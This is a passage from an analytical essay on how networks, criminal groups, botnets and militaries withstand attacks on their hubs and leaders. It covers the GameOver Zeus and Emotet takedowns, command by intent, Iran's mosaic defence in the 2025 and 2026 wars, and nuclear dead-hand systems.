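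Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume, in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, re-examined the whole argument and concluded that the results were true but "much less striking than generally thought". Random networks also break up considerably sooner when the best-connected nodes are removed first than when nodes are lost at random, which narrows the contrast with networks that have hubs. The figures for random loss exaggerate the strength of scale-free networks because they describe infinitely large ones. Removing a hub also removes all its links, so an attacker who removes 3 per cent of the nodes may destroy a large share of the links. Measured by the share of links removed, scale-free networks were no more fragile than random ones.

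An attacker gains less from a network's hubs when he has to cut each link separately. A jammer, for example, may have to silence every channel of a busy headquarters that a bomber could disable by hitting one building.

Magnien and colleagues also tested eight real networks, with varying results. In a network of film actors and another of people sharing files, the hubs were mostly linked to one another and to the same minor members, so removing some hubs did little more harm than random losses. Two maps of the Internet gave very different results. Counting each member's links is therefore not enough to predict how a particular organization will fare under attack.

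### What connectivity leaves out

Baran's measure shows whether messages can still get through. Newman, in *The structure and function of complex networks*, calls the size of the largest connected group perhaps the simplest indicator of resilience and notes that there are others, one of which is distance. In the random network of 1,000, two members are about five steps apart on average. After half the members have gone, the 400 who remain connected are about seven steps apart. If each person takes ten minutes to pass on a message, it takes 70 minutes to cross the network instead of 50, and each extra step is another chance to garble it. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, by Cohen, Erez and colleagues, likewise found that attacks on hubs disrupt a network before it reaches its breaking point.

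A network with short, intact paths may still be badly coordinated. The 1,000 people without leaders can all reach one another, but nothing in the network determines who chooses between two plans, and the Byzantine generals could fail to agree even when every messenger got through. In the hierarchy, the head can reach anyone in two steps and choose the plan. The hierarchy is much easier to break but probably better at coordinating boats, smoke and artillery.

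Baran's measure can also overstate the damage. He counted small isolated groups as lost because a nuclear force split into fragments might be unable to retaliate as planned. Hezbollah's local units kept fighting in southern Lebanon in 2024 while their central command was in disarray, though most of them might have counted as lost by Baran's measure.

The formulas also leave out how people react to an attack. They describe only the contacts that exist at one moment, so two people count as cut off even if they work in the same building and could start talking. If the 1,000 isolated members of the hierarchy know one another's names, they may have ten new section heads by the next day.

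### Criminal networks that rebuild

Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) built this reaction into a simulation in *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*. They used Dutch police intelligence on people involved in growing cannabis, which needs a chain of specialists to find premises, supply electricity, tend and cut the plants, and sell the crop. They removed people from the network by several methods, including targeting the best connected or those with particular roles. Whenever someone was removed, his associates looked for a replacement who could do the same job.

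The simulated network recovered, and after targeted attacks it could even become more efficient, because the search for replacements created new, more direct connections. But the new connections also made the criminals more visible to the police. The paper concludes that police should intervene early, before a network is well organized, and should expect disruption to take a long time.

The result depends on replacements being available and willing to take the job, which is plausible for cutting cannabis plants but less so for a rare skill. Police files also include only the people and contacts the police know about, so the real network may have been better connected than the simulated one. Still, the finding fits Price's observation that drug cartels easily find new bosses because the business pays.

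Police also often fail to arrest the people who are the best targets according to network theory. Da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation*, examined a dark-web forum for images of child abuse that the Brazilian Federal Police raided between 2014 and 2016. Only 7.4 per cent of the users shared such material. Police would have had to remove about 60 per cent of this core to break down its connections completely, and the actual arrests affected the connections about as much as random removals would have. The arrests may have done good in other ways, such as taking abusers off the streets. Even with complete data, police cannot always work out the ideal list of targets. According to *Network disruption via continuous batch removal*, a study of the Sicilian Mafia, there is no known method that is fast in every case for finding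 the smallest set of members whose removal does the most damage.

If police can reach only a small part of a network, attacking its hubs may not be the best use of their effort. *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) simulated attacks on an online drug market, using data on 16,847 sales among 7,295 users. Removing the most important members worked when the attack was large. In small attacks, removing many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more sales. Flooding the market is a content attack, and it probably works because buyers there rely mostly on signals to tell honest sellers from frauds.

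A network that is easy to break can also recover quickly. *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption*, a 2026 paper, cites comparative research in which Mafia-type networks were more fragile than decentralized or ideological terrorist networks but often recovered faster. Attacking a Mafia-type network may therefore suit an attacker who wants a few weeks of confusion better than one who wants a permanent result.

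### Botnets with central servers and without

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have hijacked with malicious software, usually without the owners noticing. The operators use it to steal bank passwords, send spam or flood websites with traffic. Botnets are a good test of network theory because researchers can take the software apart and learn exactly how commands travel. They also fit Warden's model of a system that depends on its centre better than any army does, since most hijacked computers do nothing new until the operator sends an instruction.

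In the simplest botnets, every infected computer contacts the operator's servers, so police who seize the servers control the botnet. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, in *SoK* (2013), call such botnets easy targets. Some operators therefore switched to peer-to-peer designs, in which each infected computer keeps a list of others and exchanges commands with them, so that no single server is essential.

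Peer-to-peer botnets have weaknesses of their own. Rossow and colleagues explain that an outsider can list the members and can also poison the network. He joins by posing as an infected computer and feeds false addresses into the other members' contact lists until they contact only machines he controls. The attack replaces the network's links without removing any computer or cutting any cable.

Rossow and colleagues estimated the size of the eleven peer-to-peer botnets then active, some of which had more than a million members, and tested several attacks on them. Some botnets were easy to poison, while others, including GameOver Zeus, resisted because their software checked its contacts. Even counting the members was difficult. Many infected machines sat behind home routers that blocked incoming connections, so researchers who followed contact lists from one machine to the next never reached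 them. In *Reliable Recon in Adversarial Peer-to-Peer Botnets*, Andriesse, Rossow and Bos stress that any countermeasure depends on an accurate map of the botnet, because the command channels run through the entire infected population.

### GameOver Zeus and Emotet

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords and spread CryptoLocker, which encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. The U.S. Justice Department estimated in 2014 that GameOver Zeus had infected between 500,000 and one million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million. Its operators signed their commands, so nobody else could issue orders to the infected computers, but the lists of neighbours were not signed. If a computer lost contact with all its neighbours, it checked a changing series of web addresses where the operators could leave new instructions.

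At the end of May 2014 the FBI, police forces in several other countries and private researchers attacked all of this at once. They poisoned the lists, took over or blocked the fallback addresses, and seized servers that relayed stolen data. If they had attacked only the peer-to-peer links, the infected computers could have reconnected through the fallback addresses. The Justice Department reported in July that nearly all the infected computers still active were communicating only with a server under its control. Criminals released a new version that month, without the peer-to-peer network, but it never grew as large as the old one. The alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, remained free in Russia.

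Emotet relied on central servers, but it had several hundred, arranged in layers. Infected computers contacted the outermost layer, which passed messages inwards, so seizing a few servers would have achieved little. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over the whole structure in a coordinated operation. They then used Emotet's update channel to send the infected computers a file that removed the malware in April. Police could remove it across the whole network because commands from the centre reached every infected computer.

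Emotet's operators rebuilt it in November 2021 with help from TrickBot, a separate botnet whose infected computers downloaded new copies of Emotet. Emotet had often installed TrickBot in the past, and the police had left TrickBot in place. The recovery was only partial. Researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen counted about 130,000 infected computers by March 2022, while the Justice Department had put the earlier total at more than 1.6 million over nine months.

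GameOver Zeus had the more robust shape, but only Emotet came back on a large scale. Two cases cannot settle much, but in both the network's shape affected how much work the police had to do on the day of the takedown, and what happened afterwards depended on who was still free and what help they could find.

### Takedowns in 2025 and 2026

Recent operations have been larger, but many of the networks have recovered faster than Emotet did. In May 2025 Microsoft and American, European and Japanese authorities seized or blocked about 2,300 web domains behind Lumma, a password-stealing program that Microsoft had found on 394,000 computers in two months. The security company Trend Micro reported in July that Lumma attacks were back near their earlier level. In the same week of May, police in Europe and North America shut down about 300 servers used by several criminal groups, including DanaBot's.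 A new version of the DanaBot botnet appeared six months later. The programs' developers and customers had mostly escaped arrest, and renting new servers is cheap.

Other operators have tried to make their servers' addresses impossible to seize. By the start of 2026, the Kimwolf botnet had taken over about two million devices, most of them cheap Android television boxes. It lost its domains several times in December 2025, and its operators then published their servers' address through a naming service on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record copied across thousands of independent computers. No company can delete an entry from that record, whereas a court can order a company to cancel an ordinary domain.

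The Kimwolf botnet distributed the directory in which its infected devices looked up the address of a command server. The devices still had to contact a server once they had its address, and the botnet's operator relied on a limited number of these machines. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities seized servers and domains used by Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had hijacked more than three million devices.

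## Command by intent, and how it resists disruption

Unlike the hijacked computers in a botnet, soldiers can carry on without new commands if their commander has told them the purpose and desired end state and left them to choose the means. This is command by intent, which the U.S. Army calls mission command. It descends from *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics"). Prussian reformers began to develop *Auftragstaktik* after Napoleon defeated their army at Jena in 1806, and the German drill regulations of 1888 made it official.

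### What the Army asks of its officers

The U.S. Army defines the commander's intent as a clear and concise statement of an operation's purpose and the military situation the commander wants at its end. Commanders write it themselves and try to keep it to a short paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it without looking at the order. A company commander therefore knows what both the battalion and brigade commanders want.

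In a mission order, the commander gives each unit a result to achieve and the reason for it, explains how the units' tasks fit together, and sets the few rules that keep neighbouring units out of one another's way. Each unit works out its own method.

Subordinates follow the order as long as it suits the situation. When it no longer does, the Army expects disciplined initiative, meaning they act on their own judgement within the limits of the commander's intent and report as soon as they can. An officer should first propose his new plan to his commander if he has a working radio and enough time. If he cannot reach his commander, the Army considers it his duty to decide for himself. He has to ask whether his action would further the intent, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation.

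Command by intent also depends on commanders and subordinates trusting each other and seeing the situation and the problem in much the same way. A lieutenant will not depart from his orders if he expects punishment for an honest mistake. Trust also matters between neighbouring units, because a battalion that knows how the next one is likely to react can adjust without a message.

Ulysses Grant, who commanded the Union armies in the American Civil War, gave William Sherman an order of this kind in April 1864. Sherman was to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources, and Grant left the method to him. Sherman replied with a plan and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. He understood the purpose of his campaign, so he could have kept pursuing it if the telegraph had failed. That November, under a later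 plan, he left his telegraph lines behind and marched across Georgia, and Grant heard almost nothing from him for a month.

### One order in two styles

Suppose that the brigade from the river crossing has a bridge in place and its first battalion on the far bank. The commander expects a counterattack from the east. He could give the battalion a detailed order:

> Leave the bridge at 06:00. Take the north road to Mill Hill and be in position on its eastern slope by 07:30, with two companies in front and the tanks behind. Open fire when the enemy's leading vehicles reach the canal. Stay there until you receive new orders.

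Or he could give a mission order:

> The enemy will probably send tanks from the east this morning to destroy our bridge. The rest of the brigade needs the bridge until noon. Keep enemy tanks at least four kilometres away from it until then. Mill Hill looks like the best position, but the choice is yours. 2nd Battalion has the same task south of the railway. Do not cross the canal, because our artillery will fire at anything beyond it.

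At 07:00 the enemy jams the battalion's radios. If enemy tanks then come up the north road, the detailed order works as well as the other one and may work better, because nobody has to spend time choosing a position.

Suppose that scouts see the tanks turn off the road onto a forest track that avoids Mill Hill. A commander with the detailed order knows where to stand and when to shoot, but not why. He may guess that the hill protects the bridge, but the brigade might also need it for its artillery observers, and if he leaves he may ruin a plan he does not know about. A commander with the mission order knows that the hill was only a means of protecting the bridge, so he can send his tanks to the end of the track at once. He also knows that his own artillery will not fire on them as long as they stay on the near side of the canal.

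The mission order is less useful if the tanks head south of the railway. The commander knows that 2nd Battalion is responsible for that area, but not whether it needs help, and going to its aid would leave the north road open. The order fails if shelling wrecks the bridge at 08:00 and the brigade starts building a new one six kilometres upstream. Nobody can tell the commander, so his battalion protects the wrecked bridge until noon.

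### Why less has to get through

If the commander explained the purpose of an operation the night before, the attacker cannot jam that explanation. A timetable issued in advance is also safe from jamming, but it fits only the situation its author expected, whereas a purpose remains useful in many situations.

Suppose the battalion faces eight problems in one morning and jamming stops half of all messages at random. If it needs the brigade's answer to each problem, both its report and the answer must get through, which happens one time in four. It receives about two answers and remains stuck on the other six problems. If it can solve seven of the eight within the intent, only one depends on the radio, and that one has a three-in-four chance of going unanswered.

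In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld argued that an organization with less information than its task requires can either increase its capacity to process information or redesign itself and the task to need less. If it does neither, its performance falls. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of a U.S. Marine Corps manual, opens with this passage. Van Creveld saw the history of command as an endless quest for certainty, and thought that armies had generally done better when they reduced their need for it. The Russian commanders who watched assaults by live drone video had chosen to process more information, and they lost much of that information when SpaceX disconnected their terminals.

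Command by intent also helps after a node attack, because the people who might take over already know the aim. The Army's manual uses the example of Alvin York, an American corporal in the Argonne Forest in October 1918. German fire killed his platoon leader, and the sergeant who took over sent 17 men, including York, to get behind the machine guns that were holding up the attack. They captured about 70 Germans before another machine gun killed six of the Americans and wounded three, leaving York the most senior man unhurt. He silenced the gun and brought back 132 prisoners. The Army chose this story because it ended well, and York was an exceptional shot, but it shows how a task can survive the loss of several leaders in one morning.

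Intent offers some protection against spoofing as well. A forged message ordering the battalion to leave Mill Hill would puzzle a commander who knows the brigade needs the bridge until noon, but so would a genuine change of plan. An enemy can also fake the situation instead of the orders. If he parades dummy tanks south of the railway, a commander who is free to use his judgement may rush to meet them.

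### What it needs

Command by intent works only with officers who can make good decisions alone. The Army wants repetitive, realistic training that lets juniors make their mistakes before combat. It also relies on common doctrine, which gives officers who have never met the same vocabulary and similar habits. Copies of an AI model may start with something comparable, since they share weights.

Armies often claim to practise command by intent when they do not. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Stephen Townsend, who then ran the Army's training and doctrine, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders blamed years of mandatory training, which had left junior leaders few chances to lead. An officer who has asked permission for everything in peacetime is unlikely to start acting alone when his radio fails.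 The Syrian pilots over the Bekaa Valley in 1982 had little practice in flying without their controllers, and a well-written statement of intent would not have made up for that.

Hill and Niemi (2017) argue that the doctrine starts from a preference for decentralization and does not equip officers to work out where control should lie. The Army lists considerations, such as how closely units must synchronize, how well trained they are and how much risk the commander can accept, but the list does not show officers how to weigh them against one another.

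### What it cannot do alone

Command by intent is weakest where someone has to compare distant parts of the battlefield. Suppose three battalions hold the far bank and a fourth waits in reserve. When two of the three come under attack, the reserve can save only one. Each battalion commander knows his own danger, but only somebody who hears from both can choose between them. If the reserve's commander has lost contact, he can drive towards the louder gunfire, which may not be where the brigade needs him.

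Massing fire also requires coordination. Suppose ten missile units have six missiles each, and the enemy's defences can shoot down 20 missiles at a time. If all ten units fire together, 60 missiles arrive and 40 get through. If each unit fires when it is ready, the missiles arrive six at a time and the defences can stop them all. The units could agree on a time in advance, but then they could not easily adapt if the enemy moved its defences or destroyed some of the launchers.

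Units that have lost contact may also keep pursuing an aim their commander has abandoned. A subordinate can judge only what he can see, and the reason for dropping a plan often lies elsewhere, as with the bridge six kilometres upstream.

The American airborne landing in Sicily showed both the strengths and the limits of command by intent. On the night of 9 July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered about 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones. They were supposed to form a barrier in front of the troops landing from the sea. Instead, small groups attacked whatever enemy they found, cut telephone lines and blocked roads. German reports overestimated their numbers by as much as ten times, and some commanders counterattacked against troops who were not there. The Army counts this as a success for initiative. But much of the effect came from the confusion that the scattering accidentally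 caused among the enemy, and the seaborne troops still had to supply the concentrated combat power.

### Iran's mosaic defence

Iran is the largest recent test, because its enemies killed its senior commanders at the start of two wars less than nine months apart. Its main answer to such attacks is the "mosaic defence" doctrine of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that operates alongside the regular army and protects the political system. Iranian planners had watched Saddam Hussein's centralized army fall apart in 2003. According to Mehr News Agency's *Irak-ABD Savaşından Alınan Ders; İran’ın “Mozaik Savunması” Nedir?* ("A lesson from the Iraq–US war: what is Iran's 'mosaic defence'?"), an Iranian account in Turkish, the IRGC adopted the doctrine in 2005 and later reorganized into 31 regional commands. Units that lose contact with the centre are supposed to carry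 on with tasks set in advance.

According to *Mosaic Defence* (Mohan, 2026), General Mohammad Ali Jafari supervised the design of this structure and commanded the IRGC from 2007 to 2019, while the provincial commands took shape. Each provincial command has its own intelligence, supplies, and missile and drone stocks, and can call up the Basij, a volunteer militia with branches in every neighbourhood. Senior posts have several successors named in advance, so losing two or three leaders in a row does not leave a post empty.

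Iran's provincial commands also have pre-delegated authority, meaning authority granted in advance for use if they lose contact with their superiors. Intent guides how they use that authority. A missile officer needs permission to fire, but unless he also knows the aim, he may hit the wrong target. Outsiders do not know how much of Iran's preparation consisted of explaining aims to the commands and how much of giving them target lists.

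The doctrine's link to missile fire is less obvious than news reports suggested. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) explains that the 31 commands were meant mainly for a land invasion, in which local units and the Basij would ambush the invaders and raid their supply lines. Iran's ballistic missile launchers belong to the IRGC's Aerospace Force, a separate branch with its own commander. Mohan also found no strong public evidence that the IRGC had ever practiced running the whole structure with Tehran cut off.

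### June 2025

Israel began its attack on 13 June 2025 with strikes on Iran's military leaders, killing the chief of the general staff, the head of the IRGC and the head of the IRGC's missile force, Amir Ali Hajizadeh. Iran responded with drones at first and fired no ballistic missiles for hours.

In *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates* (2025), JINSA, a Washington research institute that favours close American ties with Israel, counted about 200 Iranian missiles in the opening barrages, then 75, 30 and 65 on the next three days. By its count, Iran fired more than 20 missiles a day on only five days between 16 and 24 June. The final wave came minutes before the ceasefire. Small Wars Journal puts the total at 370 to 550 ballistic missiles, so at least two-thirds came in the first four days.

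Small Wars Journal accepts that destroyed launchers limited this fire, but argues that the deaths of commanders also threw the command structure into chaos and made the salvos less coordinated. JINSA attributes the fall after 17 June to the loss of launch capability. Fortune (2025) reports a similar explanation in an early assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group. Iran had reportedly planned to retaliate with 1,000 missiles but had fired about 200, because Israel had destroyed or damaged the launchers and silos it meant to use. The commanders' deaths may also have contributed, since carrying out a plan for 1,000 missiles takes people as well as launchers.

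### From 28 February 2026

American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'*, the defence minister, the armed forces' chief of staff and the IRGC's commander died the same day. This time Iran fired missiles within hours. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that military units were "independent and somewhat isolated" and were acting on general instructions they had received in advance.

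Iran fired 428 ballistic missiles at Israel and the Gulf states on the first day of the war, according to JINSA's *Iran’s Missile Launches Have Fallen Sharply Since Start of War, Data Shows*. That is about twice the opening barrage of June 2025, but most of the missiles were aimed at the Gulf. *Buried but not out, Iran’s ballistic missiles remain potent threat despite airstrikes* (2026), a Times of Israel article copied on QOSHE, gives about 80 missiles at Israel on the first day and 10 to 20 a day over the following weeks.

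| Ballistic missiles | June 2025 | February–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening barrages, all targets | About 200 | 428 |
| Opening barrages, at Israel | About 200 | About 80 |
| Later fire at Israel | 75, 30 and 65 a day, then more than 20 on only five of nine days | Roughly 10–20 a day |
| Length of the campaign | 12 days | Almost six weeks |

Iran opened with less fire against Israel in 2026 than in 2025, and its daily rate against Israel afterwards was similar. The clear differences in 2026 were that Iran responded sooner, hit more countries and kept firing for three times as long. The attackers partly determined how long the firing lasted, because Iran was still firing when each ceasefire began. JINSA had projected that the 2025 rate would fall below five missiles a day by 27 June if the war continued. That forecast may have been too low, because JINSA also published *Iran's Missile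 Firepower Has Almost Run Out* (2026) in March 2026, and Iran then kept firing for another month. If so, the two wars were more alike than they seem.

The later fire in 2026 looks poorly massed. Ynetnews' *Despite early Israeli and US claims, Iran and Hezbollah intensify fire* cites an Israeli research institute that counted 89 waves of attack on Israel in one week, when Iran was firing about ten ballistic missiles a day. That is less than one missile per wave, although some waves may have consisted of drones. Mohan quotes an analyst who saw a shift "from coordinated salvos to sporadic launches". Separate units firing when they could would produce this pattern, but so would a central command that wanted to send Israelis to their shelters around the clock or expose only a few launchers at a time.

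### Other explanations

Destroyed launchers explain most of the fall in Iran's missile fire in 2026. JINSA estimated in early March that Iran had lost 75 per cent of its 400 launchers. The Jewish Chronicle's *Iran appears to be running out of ballistic missiles, say experts* reports that the missiles fired at the United Arab Emirates fell from an average of 58 a day in the first two days to 10 on the fourth. If fire had shrunk in proportion to the launchers, it would have fallen to about 15 a day. The rest of the drop could come from crews hiding, units saving missiles or broken coordination. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that launches recovered slightly after the first four days, so the surviving units were still working.

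Warning time probably explains much of the faster start. Israel surprised Iran in June 2025, whereas in early 2026 Iran could see American forces gathering, and its leaders could have ordered the opening barrage before the attack. If they did, the 428 missiles fired on the first day show that units can carry out a plan after the leaders who made it have died, but not that they can fight without direction. Small Wars Journal also uses surprise to explain why the mosaic defence did not work in 2025, but Iran designed that doctrine to survive a sudden blow to its leadership.

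Some orders may still have come from the centre. In the Financial Times's *Military briefing* (2026), Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute said that Iran's local commanders knew what to do without orders but still needed some form of command and control. He suggested that missile crews might be using field telephones or messengers, and mentioned reports of a military fibre-optic system. Such lines are hard to jam or intercept, like the cables that Russian headquarters used after losing Starlink. If the lines survived, Iran resisted disruption partly by having better links, not only by needing fewer of them.

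The missile force may also have kept its commander in 2026. The strikes of 28 February killed the people above Majid Mousavi, but he still led the Aerospace Force in November. He had taken over in June 2025, after his predecessor, Hajizadeh, was killed on the first day of that year's fighting.

Larger stocks mattered less at the start, because launchers were the tighter limit. American and Israeli estimates put Iran's stock at about 2,000 ballistic missiles before June 2025, and Gulf News' *Inside Iran's 'missile cities'* reports an Israeli estimate of about 2,500 earlier in 2026. The opening barrage used only a small part of either stock. Stocks could have made a difference later, because in 2025 JINSA thought Iran might have fewer than 500 missiles left by 23 June, which would have been a reason to hold back. Iran also had several thousand shorter-range missiles that can reach the Gulf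 but not Israel, which helps explain why its opening barrage was so large once it had decided to attack its neighbours.

Araghchi's statement is the most direct evidence for the mosaic defence, but he had reasons to make it whether or not it was true. With it he told the attackers that killing more leaders would achieve nothing, and he distanced Tehran somewhat from strikes that had angered neutral states. Modern Diplomacy's *War Without a Center* argues that destroying the centre activated the doctrine and spread the war. It gives no figures, however, and Iran could have decided to attack the Gulf states before anyone killed its leaders.

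The 2026 strikes on command seem to have caused some loss of coordination, while the bombing of launchers caused most of the fall in fire. Resistance did not collapse and nobody surrendered. Units kept acting but seldom massed their missiles, as one would expect under command by intent. This does not show that the 31 commands made the difference, because Iran also fought to the end in 2025, when the doctrine supposedly failed. Mohan concludes that an attacker does better to target the missiles, their stores and the factories than the command posts, because an autonomous unit without missiles is harmless. But Warden had promised that attacking command would spare the attacker from having to destroy most of the enemy's weapons.

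### Iran rebuilds its centre

The early April ceasefire did not end the conflict. AP's *Israel says Iran launched missiles at it in the first such bombardment* (2026) reported new missiles fired at Israel on 7 June. In late June, Iran and the United States agreed to stop another exchange of attacks and return to talks, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Officials Say*.

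Meanwhile Iran was rebuilding its high command. This is called reconstitution, the rebuilding of leadership, channels or procedures after an attack has destroyed them. Khamenei's son Mojtaba had succeeded him, and in early August, more than five months after the first strikes, Mojtaba appointed a new group of hardline officers to the top military posts (Sleiman 2026, *The Militant Republic of Iran*). Units had to manage with substitutes and advance instructions for part of that time, though the ceasefire was in effect for most of it.

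By 21 November the fighting had moved mainly to the sea. Los Angeles Times' *Iran strikes 3 tankers as it shows off missile launchers* (2026) describes at least three attacks on tankers in or near the Strait of Hormuz that day, an American blockade of Iranian ports and a new Qatari attempt at mediation. The IRGC's new commander, Ahmad Vahidi, toured an underground missile base with Mousavi, who showed him a launcher that can fire two liquid-fuelled missiles. Mousavi said in Tehran Times' *‘Iran to determine the battlefield’* that his force was ready around the clock to carry out the commander-in-chief's orders, whereas in March Iranian officials had stressed that their units had little need of such orders.

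## When nobody is left who can order a halt

Units that can fight without orders may also keep fighting when their own side needs them to stop. General Winfield Scott faced a version of this problem in 1847, after defeating the Mexican army outside Mexico City. He held his troops back because he and an American diplomat feared that an advance would scatter the Mexican officials and leave nobody to negotiate with. The economist Thomas Schelling used the story in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a chapter excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). The pause did not bring peace, and Scott took the city in September. The Mexican president resigned, and the United States had to wait until February 1848 for a new government to sign a treaty.

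Scott's reasoning can be set out as an argument:

1. A force that is still able and willing to fight stops only if someone can decide to stop and the order reaches the units.
2. A successful attack on command removes the person who can decide, the links that carry his order, or both.
3. The attack can therefore prolong the fighting, and the more completely it succeeds, the longer the fighting may last.

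The first step does not apply to soldiers who give up on their own, as many Iraqis did in 1991 and 2003. Soldiers who want to keep fighting must also believe the order to stop. In 1945 the United States wanted a Japanese government that could tell its garrisons on the Pacific islands to surrender. Emperor Hirohito announced the surrender by radio, and most of them obeyed. Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda, on the Philippine island of Lubang, thought the leaflets saying the war was over were an enemy trick. He held out until 1974, when his former commander flew to the island and ordered him to stop.

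### Schelling's dilemma

Another chapter of Schelling's book, excerpted in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), applies the problem to nuclear war. Destroying the enemy government's control over its forces may make them less effective, but may also leave nobody able to surrender, arrange an armistice or dismantle the remaining weapons, which Schelling called a genuine dilemma.

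Suppose the enemy has 1,000 warheads. If his government survives and fights on, all of them reach their targets. If it survives and agrees to stop, only the first 100 do. If the attacker destroys the command system, scattered crews still deliver 300, and nobody can call them off. Let *p* be the chance that a surviving government would stop. The expected number of warheads if the attacker spares it is

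100*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000 − 900*p*

which is below 300 only if *p* is greater than about 78 per cent. With these numbers, the attacker should destroy the command system unless he is fairly sure that the enemy would stop. But if the enemy has authorized his crews to fire after losing contact, and they deliver 600 warheads instead of 300, the threshold falls to about 44 per cent.

Schelling gave no such figures. He thought that nobody could settle the question without detailed knowledge of the enemy's command system and war plans. But he presumed from history that the victor would badly want an organized enemy government that could make its forces stop.

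A halt would also be physically difficult. Schelling pointed out that bombers cannot simply stop, because they burn fuel to stay in the air and their bases may be unsafe or destroyed. Even a government in full control would have to give its forces new instructions within minutes.

### Authority to fire without the leaders

The political scientist John Steinbruner raised the danger in a 1981 article, "Nuclear Decapitation". Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that either superpower could disable the other's command system with 1 to 5 per cent of its nuclear weapons, and probably with 1 per cent, or 100 warheads from an arsenal of 10,000. Many of the victim's weapons would survive, but its military could no longer use them as a coordinated force.

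Steinbruner described two conflicting aims. Negative control means that nobody fires a weapon without authority, and positive control means that authorized orders get through and crews carry them out. In peacetime, negative control comes first. In a crisis, that priority would let an enemy disarm the whole force by killing the few people able to give the order, so armed forces shift towards positive control. This makes weapons easier to fire without the leaders at the time when the leaders are in most danger.

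Even unharmed leaders may not control everything their forces do. Steinbruner noted that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the U.S. Navy pursued Soviet submarines without the committee managing the crisis knowing beforehand.

Pre-delegation is the simplest form of positive control. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that American commanders had held authority to order nuclear retaliation from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and presumably still did. The conditions for using it included losing contact with the national leadership and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. An enemy who knew this had less reason to kill the president, because the retaliation would come anyway and a living president might have been willing to stop.

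Schelling gave a more general reason to leave the enemy some control. He argued in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat fails against someone who cannot hear it or "cannot control himself". An attacker who threatens worse to come needs the enemy's leaders to receive the threat and be able to restrain their forces.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leaders in Moscow. The United States delegated authority for the same purpose.

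Blair reconstructed a test of 13 November 1984 from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The Soviet general staff sent a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlocked the missiles, which allowed the station to act on its own. The station then ordered the launch of a rocket that carried a radio transmitter. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched towards a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. In a war, several such rockets would have flown over all the Soviet missile fields in about half an hour, and the missiles would have launched without any action by their crews.

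Sources agree that the system would be switched on only in a crisis, but disagree about whether a person would still have to decide to fire. In an interview in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described a fully automatic version in which sensors would react to light, radioactivity and pressure, and nobody would need to push a button. Another Soviet general, Andrian Danilevich, said that the military had explored automatic systems but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several other people interviewed for the same study said the automatic trigger was deployed.

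In a third version, three or four duty officers in a deep bunker would check that the system was on, that they had lost contact with the leadership, and that nuclear weapons were exploding. According to a 2009 Daily Kos interview with the author of a book on the Dead Hand, they had the authority to launch if all three conditions held. Blair's version is in between, with a small team carrying out mechanical steps in an otherwise automatic process. RAND has continued to treat the system as automated, and lists a false alarm from it as one of three ways a nuclear war could start by accident.

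Whether an officer or a sensor triggers the launch matters for ending a war, because an officer might refuse. But even the officers would have had no authority to offer or accept terms.

Perimeter may have made a war less likely to start. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes two of the people involved, who said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders who might otherwise launch too early. A leader with less than ten minutes to judge a warning can risk waiting if he knows that his forces will retaliate even if he dies. According to a 2012 essay in West Hawaii Today, one of the two, Valery Yarynich, also thought it "utter stupidity" to keep the system secret, since it could deter only an adversary who knew about it.

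### Who attacked Oman?

Iran in 2026 was a non-nuclear test case. On 1 March, the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, drones hit the Omani port of Duqm and injured a worker. Oman had been hosting indirect talks between Iran and the United States. Asked about attacks like this one, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi spoke of isolated units with advance instructions. He told Al Jazeera that what had happened in Oman "was not our choice" (Arab Times, *Iran’s military units are acting independently*, 2026).

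If Araghchi, the foreign minister, was right that isolated units had attacked Oman, they had struck a country whose help Tehran needed to end the war. But he also said the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets, so at least some messages were getting through. Two days later Iran's General Staff contradicted him and denied that its forces had carried out the attacks, according to Message of Wisdom's *Iran denies attacks on Oman as it warns of US-Israeli ‘false-flag’ ops* (2026).

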